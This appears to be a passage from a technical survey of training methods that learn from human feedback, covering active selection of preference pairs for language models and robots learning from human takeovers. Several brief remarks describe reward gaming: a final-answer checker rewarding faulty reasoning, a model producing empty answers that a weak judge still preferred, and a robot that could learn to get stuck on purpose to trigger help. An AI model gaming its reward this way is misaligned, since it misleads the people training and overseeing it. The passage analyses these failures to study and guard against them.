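*WildTrace* (2026) retrained the stages of Olmo 3 Instruct from the published data and gives the settings. The last stage used GRPO, in which the model answers each prompt eight times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If a checker accepts three of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct answer is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one 0.375 below, so the model shifts towards the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing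 from the prompt, which is a reason to begin with imitation, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

The RL-Zero version shows that developers can skip the separate imitation stage when answers are easy to check, although the base model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. A confident tone might sway a human judge but not a fixed rule. However, a rule that checks only the final number rewards a faulty argument that happens to reach the right result. Fixed rules also don't cover advice, stories and other answers without a simple test, so developers still depend on judgements from people or from models that stand in for them.

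## Choosing which answers people compare in language-model training

InstructGPT's contractors ranked whatever answers the model wrote. A model that has learned from demonstrations can write dozens of readable answers to any prompt, so a learner that uses active querying has many more comparisons to choose from than an Atari agent or a robot arm has. Since 2024, researchers have reported that choosing comparisons reduces the number of labels needed by between a third and nine tenths, but others have found that random pairs work just as well.

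### Which prompt, and which two answers

The learner can choose both the prompt and which two of the model's answers to show people. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs.

To choose prompts, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, measured how unsure the model was about what to write. The model wrote $N = 8$ answers to each prompt $x$, and the program averaged their log probabilities:

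$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_n \mid x)$$

A prompt has high entropy when the model spreads its probability over many answers, which is only loosely related to what people prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, and long answers tend to raise entropy because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. In the experiments, choosing prompts by entropy alone was hardly better than choosing them at random.

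Many rules for choosing pairs need several reward models. Training several full-sized ones would take a lot of compute, so many systems share one large network and add small ones on top, each of which produces its own score. The small networks start with different random weights. Training on labels makes their scores similar for familiar kinds of answers, but some of the random differences remain for unfamiliar ones.

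Four ideas account for most of the rules:

- Reward uncertainty favours the pair whose difference in score the learner knows least precisely. *ActiveDPO* (2025) applies this to the reward contained in a DPO policy, and measures how much a pair differs from earlier ones, much as BRIDGE does with its matrix $V$.
- Predicted disagreement is the ensemble rule that Christiano and colleagues used. If one reward model puts the difference in score at 4 points and another at 8, the score is very uncertain, but both are at least 98 per cent sure of what the person will choose, so this rule passes over the pair.
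- Diversity favours prompts that are unlike those people have already labelled.
- Sampling draws plausible reward models at random and shows the answers that they rate highest.

Some rules for choosing which answers to compare have proven guarantees. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantees for rules from classical experimental design mainly cover the worst case, and proposes a rule whose guarantee depends on how hard the particular problem is.

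### Ignorance and disagreement

A learner may predict a 50 per cent chance that people will prefer one answer to another because it hasn't learned what they prefer, or because it has learned that they are divided. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

Suppose the learner has four reward models and two candidate pairs of answers. One pair is two names for a cat, and earlier labels show that people split evenly over such names. The other is two translations into Welsh. One translation contains a mistake that any Welsh speaker would notice, but the reward models were trained on almost no Welsh.

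| | Two names for a cat | Two Welsh translations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that a person picks the first, for each reward model | 52%, 50%, 50%, 48% | 90%, 85%, 15%, 10% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the separate predictions | 0.999 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Information gain | 0.001 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Average prediction after one person picks the first | 50% | 78% |

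A rule that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish these pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes such a rule, which treats a single model's prediction as confident when it is close to 0 or 1. Information gain selects the Welsh pair. It uses the same formula as DemPref, and researchers in this field often call it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

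One answer from a Welsh speaker gives more weight to the two reward models that predicted it, which moves the average prediction from 50 to 78 per cent. An answer about cat names leaves the prediction at 50 per cent, and a thousand more would too. For classification tasks, *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more information about each case when most of it does not. For cat names, that could mean recording who gave each answer, since one person's taste may be predictable even when a crowd's is not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose both the comparison and the rater, using an estimate of each rater's reliability.

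In practice, learners estimate both kinds of uncertainty imperfectly. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that the models' own measures do not always match how much people disagree. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) studied labelling emotions in text. Its model estimated fairly well which emotions people would disagree about, but choosing texts by BALD failed badly, while choosing them at random remained stable.

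Asking several people to compare the same pair of answers directly measures how much they disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per comparison to train reward models that also predict how divided people are. But every repeated label takes effort that could have gone to labeling a new pair.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) chose which steps of a model's reasoning to label. It found that combining ensemble disagreement with how close the prediction was to 50 per cent worked better than using either alone. A reasoning step is usually right or wrong, so a prediction near 50 per cent probably reflects ignorance more often there than it does for a matter of taste, such as cat names.

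### Sampling plausible reward models

Even a question that reduces ignorance may not help the model write better answers. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible and give these scores to three answers:

| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −2.0 |

The two reward models differ most about B against C. One gives B a 55 per cent chance of winning and the other 97 per cent, so selecting by predicted disagreement picks this pair. But both rank C last, and finding out exactly how bad it is won't help the learner choose between A and B.

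Double Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The program draws a reward model at random and takes the answer that model scores highest, then keeps drawing until a model gives a different top answer. Here it shows A and B. If 95 of 100 reward models scored A highest, the program would usually keep drawing until it reached one of the other five, so A would still be compared with an answer that few models score highest. After a set number of failed draws, the program picks the second answer at random. Like AURORA's condition for asking, the method concentrates on answers that could still be the best.

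### The first experiments, in 2024

The earliest results used models that are now small or outdated. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each randomly chosen prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers and the program picked two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices then labeled which of the two was better. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Choosing pairs by predicted disagreement did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting answers that were already unlikely to be the best.

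Part of the gain may have come from showing people better answers. In the test, the reward model had to pick the best of 100 answers, while random pairs mostly show ordinary ones. But a rule that favoured high scores without measuring uncertainty was much less efficient than Thompson sampling, so the uncertainty estimates probably helped too.

Dwaracherla and colleagues left the language model unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also used Thompson sampling and reported positive results with a language model that learned during the process.

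Muldrew and colleagues trained the policy directly with DPO. They chose pairs for which the model predicted the largest difference in reward, in the hope of finding cases where it was confidently wrong. DPO's training step is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.88 if the model favours the losing answer by 2 points, but only 0.12 if it favours the winner by 2 points. The chosen pairs did include many confident mistakes.

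They tested the rule on completing film reviews and summarising Reddit posts, using models with about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. After 512 labels, summaries from the model trained on chosen pairs beat human-written ones 60 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the model trained on random pairs. For film reviews, 512 chosen pairs worked almost as well as 768 random ones. Across both tasks, the average improvement was between 1 and 6 percentage points.

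*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used choices people had already made between Reddit summaries. The program hid about 93,000 labels and revealed only those it selected. An ensemble on top of a 7-billion-parameter language model learned to predict the labels. BALD did no better than random selection, as Gleave and Irving had found in 2022.

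Melo and colleagues blame redundancy. The highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical, as with the batches for robot arms, and only about 70 per cent of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct.

Their method adds a bonus for prompts that are far from those already selected, using distances between neighbouring points as PEBBLE's exploration reward does. With this bonus, it needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices between Reddit summaries equally well, and 68 per cent fewer for summaries of news articles. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. The experiment measured only how well the ensemble predicted people's choices, not whether a language model trained with the ensemble wrote better summaries.

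### Tenfold savings in 2026

Asghari, Chute and colleagues report the largest gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They started with Gemma 9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters already trained on demonstrations, and used 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to science. The current model generated 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers selected the pair on which the predictions of 100 small networks disagreed most, and used a simulated judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose the better answer. They updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels.

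The system matched one that used 200,000 labels, with fewer than 20,000 of its own. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them shows which reading the judge considers correct.

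Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The baseline collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, then trained the reward model and the policy. Besides selecting pairs, the new system kept collecting labels on its latest answers and added a small reward to every answer used in training, which prevented the collapse common in such systems. Asghari and colleagues also trained a version that kept these two features but chose pairs at random. It did much better than the baseline, and selecting pairs improved the result further, but they don't report how many labels selection alone saved.

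They also project that their method would need only a million labels to match the baseline with a billion. The evidence for this claim is much weaker, because they measured the baseline only up to 200,000 labels and the projection extends its curve to 5,000 times that number. They also fitted a formula in which the win rate keeps rising towards 100 per cent, whereas all the curves in the 2024 experiments with Gemini Nano appeared to level off.

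*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected which answers to compare when building datasets that other models can train on. Thirty open models answered each prompt, an ensemble predicted the quality of the answers, a rule chose two of them, and a large language model compared the pair. The best rules picked one answer that might be very good and one that might be very bad. These rules matched or beat existing ways of building such datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

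The best pair for learning a reward model is not necessarily the best one for training a policy. A reward model can learn more from pairs whose outcome is uncertain. If the learner is already 95 per cent sure that the good answer will win, the label provides at most 0.29 bits about people's preferences. But a pair with a clear contrast can still be a useful training example for the policy.

### When random pairs do as well

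In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested a two-step rule like that of Muldrew and colleagues on newer models. The rule chose prompts by the entropy of the model's answers, then chose pairs of answers by the predicted difference in reward. Chosen and random pairs had the same label budget. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 acted as judges.

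Choosing pairs had no consistent benefit over picking them at random. In the harmlessness test with the reward model Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 62 per cent of the time with chosen pairs and 61 per cent with random ones. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random pairs were clearly better, at 85 per cent compared with 66 per cent for chosen pairs.

Selection did seem to prevent some training failures. With two of the judges, training Gemma-2B on random pairs reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points, while training on chosen pairs left it almost unchanged. But each average comes from only three runs, and the results with random pairs varied enormously. In one failed run, the model produced only empty answers, and the judge still rated them above the original model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time. So a win rate from a weak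 judge is poor evidence that either way of choosing pairs has worked.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much that they need little steering, and that their own answers vary enough for random pairs to work well. The first explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, since Asghari and colleagues found large gains with a bigger model than any Oh and colleagues tested. Oh and colleagues also used a different rule for choosing pairs, without an ensemble, so their result counts against choosing pairs by a DPO policy's own predictions, not against every kind of active querying.

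The source of the answers may matter too. Melikidze and colleagues also favoured large differences in quality, but their answers came from 30 models of very different ability. Two answers from the same policy are often similar, so there is less to gain from choosing which pairs people compare.

### Savings with simulated judges and with people

| Model | Source of labels | Baseline | Result of choosing |
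|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia, about 800 million parameters | GPT-4 | Random pairs | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
| Gemini Nano | Simulated judge | Random pairs | About 90% fewer labels |
| Gemma 9B | Simulated judge | Random pairs from the starting model | Over 90% fewer labels, partly from other changes |
| One base model trained on each dataset | Large language model | Existing ways of building datasets | Up to 83% fewer labels |
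| Four models with up to 7 billion parameters | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs from the current model | No consistent saving |
| Ensemble on a 7-billion-parameter model | People | Random pairs | 33% fewer labels on Reddit, 68% on news |

Only Melo and colleagues used labels from people. Their method needed 33 to 68 per cent fewer labels than random selection, which means random selection needed 1.5 to 3 times as many. In the best simulated results, random selection needed about 10 times as many. The type of judge may not explain the whole difference, because Melo and colleagues could select only pairs that people had already labelled, while simulated judges could label new answers.

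Simulated judges reproduce some human inconsistency. Dwaracherla and colleagues' judge chose at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry model, and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62 per cent of the time. Two people drawn from a group that splits 75 to 25 on every question would agree about as often. GPT-4 was much more consistent, repeating its answer more than 90 per cent of the time in Muldrew and colleagues' check of 50 pairs.

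But a simulated judge's choices all come from a single scoring function, which another network can learn. Crowd workers may not share a single scoring function, which could be why choosing the questions gave no advantage with their labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. None of the six experiments in the table had people compare newly chosen answers, so the tenfold savings have not been tested with human raters.

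### Costs that label counts leave out

Selection takes computing time. In Oh and colleagues' system, one round of choosing, labelling and training took 181 seconds with chosen pairs and 9 seconds with random ones. The extra computing depends heavily on the design. Asghari and colleagues' small networks added less than 5 per cent to the size of the reward model, and Melo and colleagues processed each text with the large model only once, then reused the results. Muldrew and colleagues retrained the policy from its starting point after every 128 labels, which makes sense only if labels cost far more than computing.

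Selecting questions also slows down human labeling. A team that uses random pairs can send all its questions to raters at once. With 20,000 labels in batches of 64, Asghari and colleagues' method needs more than 300 rounds, and each must finish before the program can choose the next questions. A simulated judge answers immediately, but if human raters returned one batch a day, the process would take about ten months. Larger batches would shorten it but bring back the problem of redundant questions.

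Chosen questions can also be harder to answer. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between raters at 60 to 75 per cent, and it may be lower for pairs that a program selects for being hard to predict. An answer that is right 75 per cent of the time provides at most 0.19 bits, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time provides at most 0.03. If selection lowered reliability from 75 to 60 per cent, people would need to answer more than six times as many questions to provide the same information, which would cancel most of a tenfold reduction in the number of questions.

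## Robots that learn preferences from human takeovers

In most of the systems described so far, people had to stop and judge behaviour that a program showed them. But a robot doing a real task often already has a person watching it, ready to take control if something goes wrong. A takeover implies a comparison, because the person presumably expects their own actions to work better than what the robot was doing or about to do. Several groups now train robots on these implied comparisons, without asking anyone to compare clips.

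The robot usually starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations. A person supervises it and corrects it when it errs, and the program treats the correction as better than the robot's own behaviour. The person decides when to help, so these systems do not actively query the person, unlike robots that ask for help.

HG-DAgger, an older method from 2019, also lets people take over, but it only adds their corrections to the demonstrations and repeats behavior cloning, so the policy learns nothing from what it did wrong.

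### An early plan for the stages

In *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) proposed an order for different kinds of human help, modelled on a teacher who gradually does less as a student learns. In the first stage, the person has full control and demonstrates the task. In the second, the machine acts and the person takes over when necessary. In the third, the person only rates the machine's behaviour. In the last, the machine practises alone, using a reward learned from the earlier stages.

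They also suggested three signals for moving to the next stage: the policy reaches a set level of performance, one kind of help runs out, or the machine's actions have a higher expected reward than the person's. The third signal depends on an accurate reward model, which is hard to guarantee for behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

Waytowich and colleagues reported no experiments. A follow-up, *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), implemented the first two stages by cloning a policy, letting a person oversee it, and retraining it on the demonstrations and corrections together. The original plan also based a reward signal on the extent of each takeover, so takeovers were already meant for evaluating the machine as well as teaching it. Newer systems develop the use of takeovers for evaluation.

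### Marking the ten steps before a takeover

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, present a method called HAPO. It improves vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Training has four steps:

1. The model clones human demonstrations of the task.
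2. The robot attempts the task while an operator watches. When it gets into difficulty, the operator steers it with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held controller.
3. The program labels the robot's last 10 actions before each takeover as undesirable. It labels everything else, whether the robot or the person did it, as desirable.
4. The policy trains on these labels and on the demonstrations, and the improved policy goes back to step 2.

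Direct preference optimisation needs two answers to the same prompt, but a robot that has knocked something over can't return to the same moment and try something else. Xia and colleagues therefore adapted KTO, a language-model method that needs only a good or bad label for each example. For an action $a$ after observation $o$, it compares the new policy with the policy from the start of the round:

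$$r = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$$

Training then maximises the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if the action is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the loss for direct preference optimisation, and $z_0$ estimates how far the new policy has moved from the old one overall. Suppose $z_0$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1. An undesirable action has a value of 0.52 if its probability hasn't changed, 0.69 if the probability has halved, and 0.99 if it has fallen to a hundredth. Reducing the probability further adds almost nothing to the value, so training does little more to suppress mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

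The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ fix a problem that language models don't have. The model divides each movement into numbered intervals and predicts a number. A prediction in the neighbouring interval counts as wrong, even though the robot would move almost identically. HAPO therefore converts the predictions back into movements and measures their distance $l$ from the recorded ones. With $w$ as an example's share of the total distance in its batch,

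$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w} \qquad\qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

If both constants are 5, a desirable action has a weight of 0.39 when $w$ is 0.1 and 0.92 when $w$ is 0.5, so training concentrates on good movements that the policy can't yet reproduce. For undesirable actions, the weights at the same values of $w$ are 0.61 and 0.08, so training concentrates on mistakes that the policy is still close to making.

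Xia and colleagues used 300 demonstrations and 50 recordings with takeovers for each of four simulated tasks. For a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, they used 100 demonstrations and 20 recordings with takeovers. People made the corrections in both cases.

| Method | Average success, four simulated tasks | Success, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy before any takeovers | 40.5% | 65% |
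| Cloning the corrections as well | 39.0% | 65% |
| Comparing whole trajectories | 41.5% | 75% |
| KTO without HAPO's weights | 44.5% | not listed |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 85% |

The paper prints an average of 43.5 per cent for KTO, but KTO's four scores average 44.5. HAPO's gains in simulation are modest. If each task had 50 trials, HAPO succeeded in 96 of 200 and the cloned policy in 81, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The real robot had only 20 trials per condition, so 85 and 65 per cent mean 17 and 13 successes. But HAPO also did better on two more real tasks and when the researchers changed the position, background or colour of the objects, so chance is a less likely explanation.

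HAPO also preserved the policy's existing skills. After training on takeovers from altered versions of three simulated tasks, a policy that cloned the corrections fell from 39.3 to 30.7 per cent on the original versions, while one trained with HAPO rose to 45.3 per cent. Xia and colleagues attribute this to $z_0$ and the reference policy, which discourage large changes to the policy being trained.

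### One takeover, several predicted states

After a person corrects a robot, it may repeat the mistake a fraction of a second later in a slightly different state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method, PPL, that also applies each correction to states the robot would soon have reached. PPL has no separate demonstration stage. Its policy starts untrained, and the person drives one or two full runs before handing over control.

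A program predicts where the robot will be over the next 10 steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the screen. The person takes over if the path looks dangerous. Suppose a simulated car is heading straight for a parked lorry and the driver steers left. The program records that steering left is better than going straight in the current state, and also in the next $L$ predicted states, each closer to the lorry. The policy learns from these pairs with the loss

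$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\big)$$

where $a^+$ is the person's action and $a^-$ the robot's. This resembles direct preference optimisation without a reference policy. PPL also clones the corrections in the states where the person made them.

If $L$ is too small, the pairs cover few of the dangerous states. If it is too large, many pairs are wrong, because a gentle turn that would have been right at first won't avoid the lorry from two metres away. Cai and colleagues express this in a bound on how much worse the policy is than the person:

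$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_h$ is the person's policy, $\pi_n$ is the robot's policy, and $\epsilon$ is the training error. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the pairs differ from the states the robot visits. $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the recorded actions differ from what the person and the robot would do in those states. A larger $L$ should lower $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ and raise $\delta_{\text{pref}}$.

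The bound explains the trade-off but can't predict performance in the driving task, because both differences are total variation distances. These distances reach their maximum of 1 when comparing a finite list of records with a continuous range of states or actions. $L$ therefore had to be chosen by experiment, and $L = 4$ worked best in the driving simulator.

Five students with driving licences acted as supervisors in that simulator. Every method in the table except behavioural cloning was trained for 10,000 steps, including the steps that the supervisor controlled.

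| Method | Steps controlled by a person | Success in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help | 3,200 | 45% |
| PVP, which learns action values from takeovers | 4,900 | 46% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |

The human drivers succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A full PPL run took 12 minutes. The person had to watch throughout but controlled the car for only 29 per cent of the steps.

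A trained network replaced the person in the other experiments. When a simulated arm had to wipe a whiteboard, PPL reached an 80 per cent success rate with 200 steps of expert control, while PVP reached 58 per cent with 2,300. When the arm had to place a metal ring over a peg, the two methods used similar amounts of expert control, and PPL succeeded 51 per cent of the time and PVP 35 per cent.

Cai and colleagues also used the network to test each part of PPL in the driving task. The full method reached 81 per cent success, cloning the corrections alone 42 per cent, and the comparisons alone 4 per cent. When they replaced the robot's rejected actions with random ones, success fell to 38 per cent. These results are good evidence that the robot's actual mistakes are informative, and that comparisons work here only alongside imitation.

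In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) brought the preview to real robot arms with a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path in the room. During a takeover, the policy keeps making plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. PHIL pairs each rejected plan of 30 actions with the 30 actions the robot executed under the operator's control from the same state. It therefore doesn't need to assume, as PPL does, that one correction fits several later states.

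With only five correction episodes per condition, PHIL averaged 70.3 per cent on real tasks with one kind of policy and 76.9 per cent with another, compared with 44.0 and 57.8 per cent for HG-DAgger. The two methods differ in both the timing of the takeovers and the training objective, so these results don't show how much each difference contributed.

### Steering a frozen policy

HAPO, PPL and PHIL change the policy's parameters. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the cloned policy unchanged and adjusts its actions while it runs. The robot uses $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that turns random numbers into a sequence of actions in several small steps. At each step, a learned velocity $v$ determines how the numbers change.

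For each of four tasks, which involve plugging in an Ethernet, USB, SATA or charger connector, the system learns as follows:

1. The policy clones 50 demonstrations, and its parameters then stay fixed.
2. People supervise 50 more episodes and take over when necessary.
3. For every stretch of 10 human actions, the program asks the frozen policy what it would have done from the same starting state.
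4. A separate network learns a score $F$ that ranks the human actions above the robot's, using the Bradley–Terry model.

When the robot works alone, the program first estimates the action that the current numbers are heading towards, and then adds a push in the direction that raises the score:

$$\hat{a} = a_t + (1-t)\,v \qquad\qquad a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,\big(v + \lambda\,\nabla F(s,\hat{a})\big)$$

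Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), $\delta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose the planned sideways movement is 2 mm and the velocity is 4 at $t = 0.5$. The estimated final movement is $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$ mm. Suppose also that a smaller movement would raise the score, with a gradient of −1. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the next value is 2.2 mm, compared with 2.4 mm without the push.

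Even when a score ranks actions correctly, its gradient may steer the robot much too strongly. One penalty therefore limits the gradient on the takeover data, and a second keeps it close to zero near demonstrated actions. At the normal steering strength, success fell to 15 per cent without the first penalty and to 5 per cent without the second. With neither penalty, the robot became unstable, and weakening the steering until it was stable again gave no improvement over the frozen policy.

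| Method | Average success on real tasks |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 69.0% |
| Steering by a value learned from successes and failures | 76.0% |
| Learning better starting noise from takeovers | 78.5% |
| Cloning the corrections | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90.5% |
| Drawing five plans and choosing the one with the highest score | 92.0% |

Each method had 200 trials, and the improvement over the frozen policy is far too large to be chance. The advantage over cloning the corrections, 181 successes to 169, is less certain. Cloning worked much better here than in HAPO's experiments, so takeovers can be useful even when the learner ignores what the robot did wrong. Choosing among five plans did at least as well as steering, which suggests that the learned score matters more than how the robot uses it. When Tang and colleagues randomly reversed the preferences in training, success dropped to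 63.5 per cent, below the frozen policy's rate.

The people controlled the robot for about two to five seconds per episode, which adds up to at most about four minutes over 50 episodes. The first 10 episodes raised success by 9.5 percentage points and the last 10 by 1.5.

### Preferences about style

These experiments measure whether the robot finishes its task. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) studies a case where several results are acceptable but the person wants a particular one. A two-armed robot folded trousers, sleeved tops and T-shirts, each in three possible styles.

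For each style, the researchers trained a policy on 60 demonstrations of the preferred style and, as rejected examples, 60 of another style. Operators collected 20 of the demonstrations in each set of 60 by taking over from a partly trained policy. A reference policy had learned the third style from 100 demonstrations. The takeovers supplied examples of the preferred behaviour, while the rejected examples were competent folds in the wrong style, not the robot's own errors.

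Moletta and colleagues compared several ways of learning from these examples. Their method, RKO, labels each example separately, like KTO, and gives more weight to preferred and rejected examples that look alike. The table shows scores averaged over the three styles, where 1 means every pick and place was correct.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeved tops | T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the preferred demonstrations | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
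| Direct preference optimisation | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

RKO beat cloning for all nine combinations of garment and style, but each combination had only 10 runs and the scores varied widely. A statistical test that counted scores of at least 0.75 as successes gave an 87 per cent probability that RKO was better than cloning for trousers, and 70 per cent for sleeved tops. Direct preference optimisation was no better than cloning on average, so rejected examples helped only with some training objectives.

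If someone takes over from a robot that is folding a shirt correctly, the takeover alone doesn't show whether the robot was about to fail or was using a style that the person dislikes. Moletta and colleagues' set-up avoids this ambiguity by specifying which style the learner should reject.

### When a takeover is a poor comparison

People often step in for reasons that don't match what these programs assume. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through 24 training runs. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, though its action at that moment was hardly worse than at other times. The researchers estimated that people's corrective actions were worse than the actions in ordinary human demonstrations and did not consistently bring the robot closer to success.

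Turning every such action into a comparison will therefore probably produce some wrong labels. The problem may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could only estimate how good each action was, and a correction can be worthwhile as a whole even if some of its movements are clumsy. But PPL's assumption that the person always knows and performs the best action is risky.

Late takeovers are a separate problem. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) noticed in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, or waited to see whether the robot would recover. People may also wait longer as a policy improves and they begin to trust it. If a driver takes over just before the car hits a tree, the correction shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. In a simulated walking task with a simulated expert and equal amounts of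 data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when trained on prompt corrections and 3,343 when trained on late ones.

Late takeovers are a particular problem for HAPO. The demonstrations on its real robot ran at 20 actions a second, and at that rate its 10-step window covers half a second. If the person reacts a second after the mistake, HAPO labels the mistake as desirable and the harmless movements after it as undesirable. A longer window would catch more mistakes but also mislabel more good actions. When Zhu and colleagues tried labelling every state in a 30-step window as bad, the policy performed poorly.

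In their own method, the person rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The program then compares stretches of driving. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3, and another had no takeover at a time when the supervisor would have stepped in at level 2. The first must contain more accumulated error, so the program ranks it as worse. If the levels were reversed, it would not compare the two, because an inattentive supervisor may have let something worse pass.

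People supervised three driving simulations. On a motorway, 34 per cent of the method's runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger, but the method needed more than 2,200 takeovers. At a roundabout, the method's rate was 24 per cent and HG-DAgger's was 36 per cent. At an intersection, the rates were 40 and 45 per cent, and the two methods completed the task about equally often. The method's motorway rate rose to 58 per cent when the program used rough target levels instead of the levels people reported, so it is worth asking people to report them.

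PPL and PHIL use previews to try to prevent late takeovers. PHIL and PreferenceFlow compare what the person did during the takeover with what the robot would have done from the same state, so they don't label particular earlier actions as bad. The label can then be right even if the person stepped in late, but the robot still learns to recover from the problem rather than avoid it.

During a takeover, however, the robot's plan may become good before the person lets go. PHIL treats the last plan shown before release as accepted and leaves it out of the rejected examples. PreferenceFlow makes no such exception. It also compares the person's actions, which respond to events as they happen, with a robot plan made entirely at the start of the stretch. This favours the person more as the stretch gets longer, but ten actions take only a third of a second, so the bias is probably small.

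PreferenceFlow's score could also learn to recognise human movements instead of good ones, so it rates each action separately. When Tang and colleagues let the network relate the actions to each other, the success rate fell from 90.5 to 77 per cent. They suspect that the network had learned the operators' steering style, but did not test this.

Teegavarapu and colleagues make a weaker assumption and don't treat takeovers as comparisons. Their robot has a task reward and adds a small bonus for actions the person took, which encourages it to try them. It leaves the bonus out of its estimates of future reward, because otherwise it could learn to get stuck on purpose so that someone would take over. As takeovers become rare, the bonus loses its influence, and the robot can use the task reward to unlearn bad corrections. Unlike the comparison methods, this method needs a reward that indicates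 when the task is done.

People also correct the same problem differently. One may grasp an object from the left and another from the right, and both may succeed. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the trained policy often favoured a different solution from the person's. Cai and colleagues told participants in the PPL experiments to put safety first and then guide the car towards their own driving preferences, so a correction could reflect either. HAPO, PPL and PreferenceFlow store the actions but not who performed them, so if several operators supervise the same robot, a disagreement between them looks the same in the data as a mistake. Training a separate policy for each style, as in the cloth study, avoids this, but every new style needs its own demonstrations.

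## Asking for demonstrations where the robot is unsure

A takeover happens only if a person notices a problem in time. A learner can also look for situations where it is unsure what to do and ask the expert to act in them. The expert answers with an action or a whole demonstration, which is added directly to the policy's training data without the need for a reward model.

### DAgger and the cost of labelling everything

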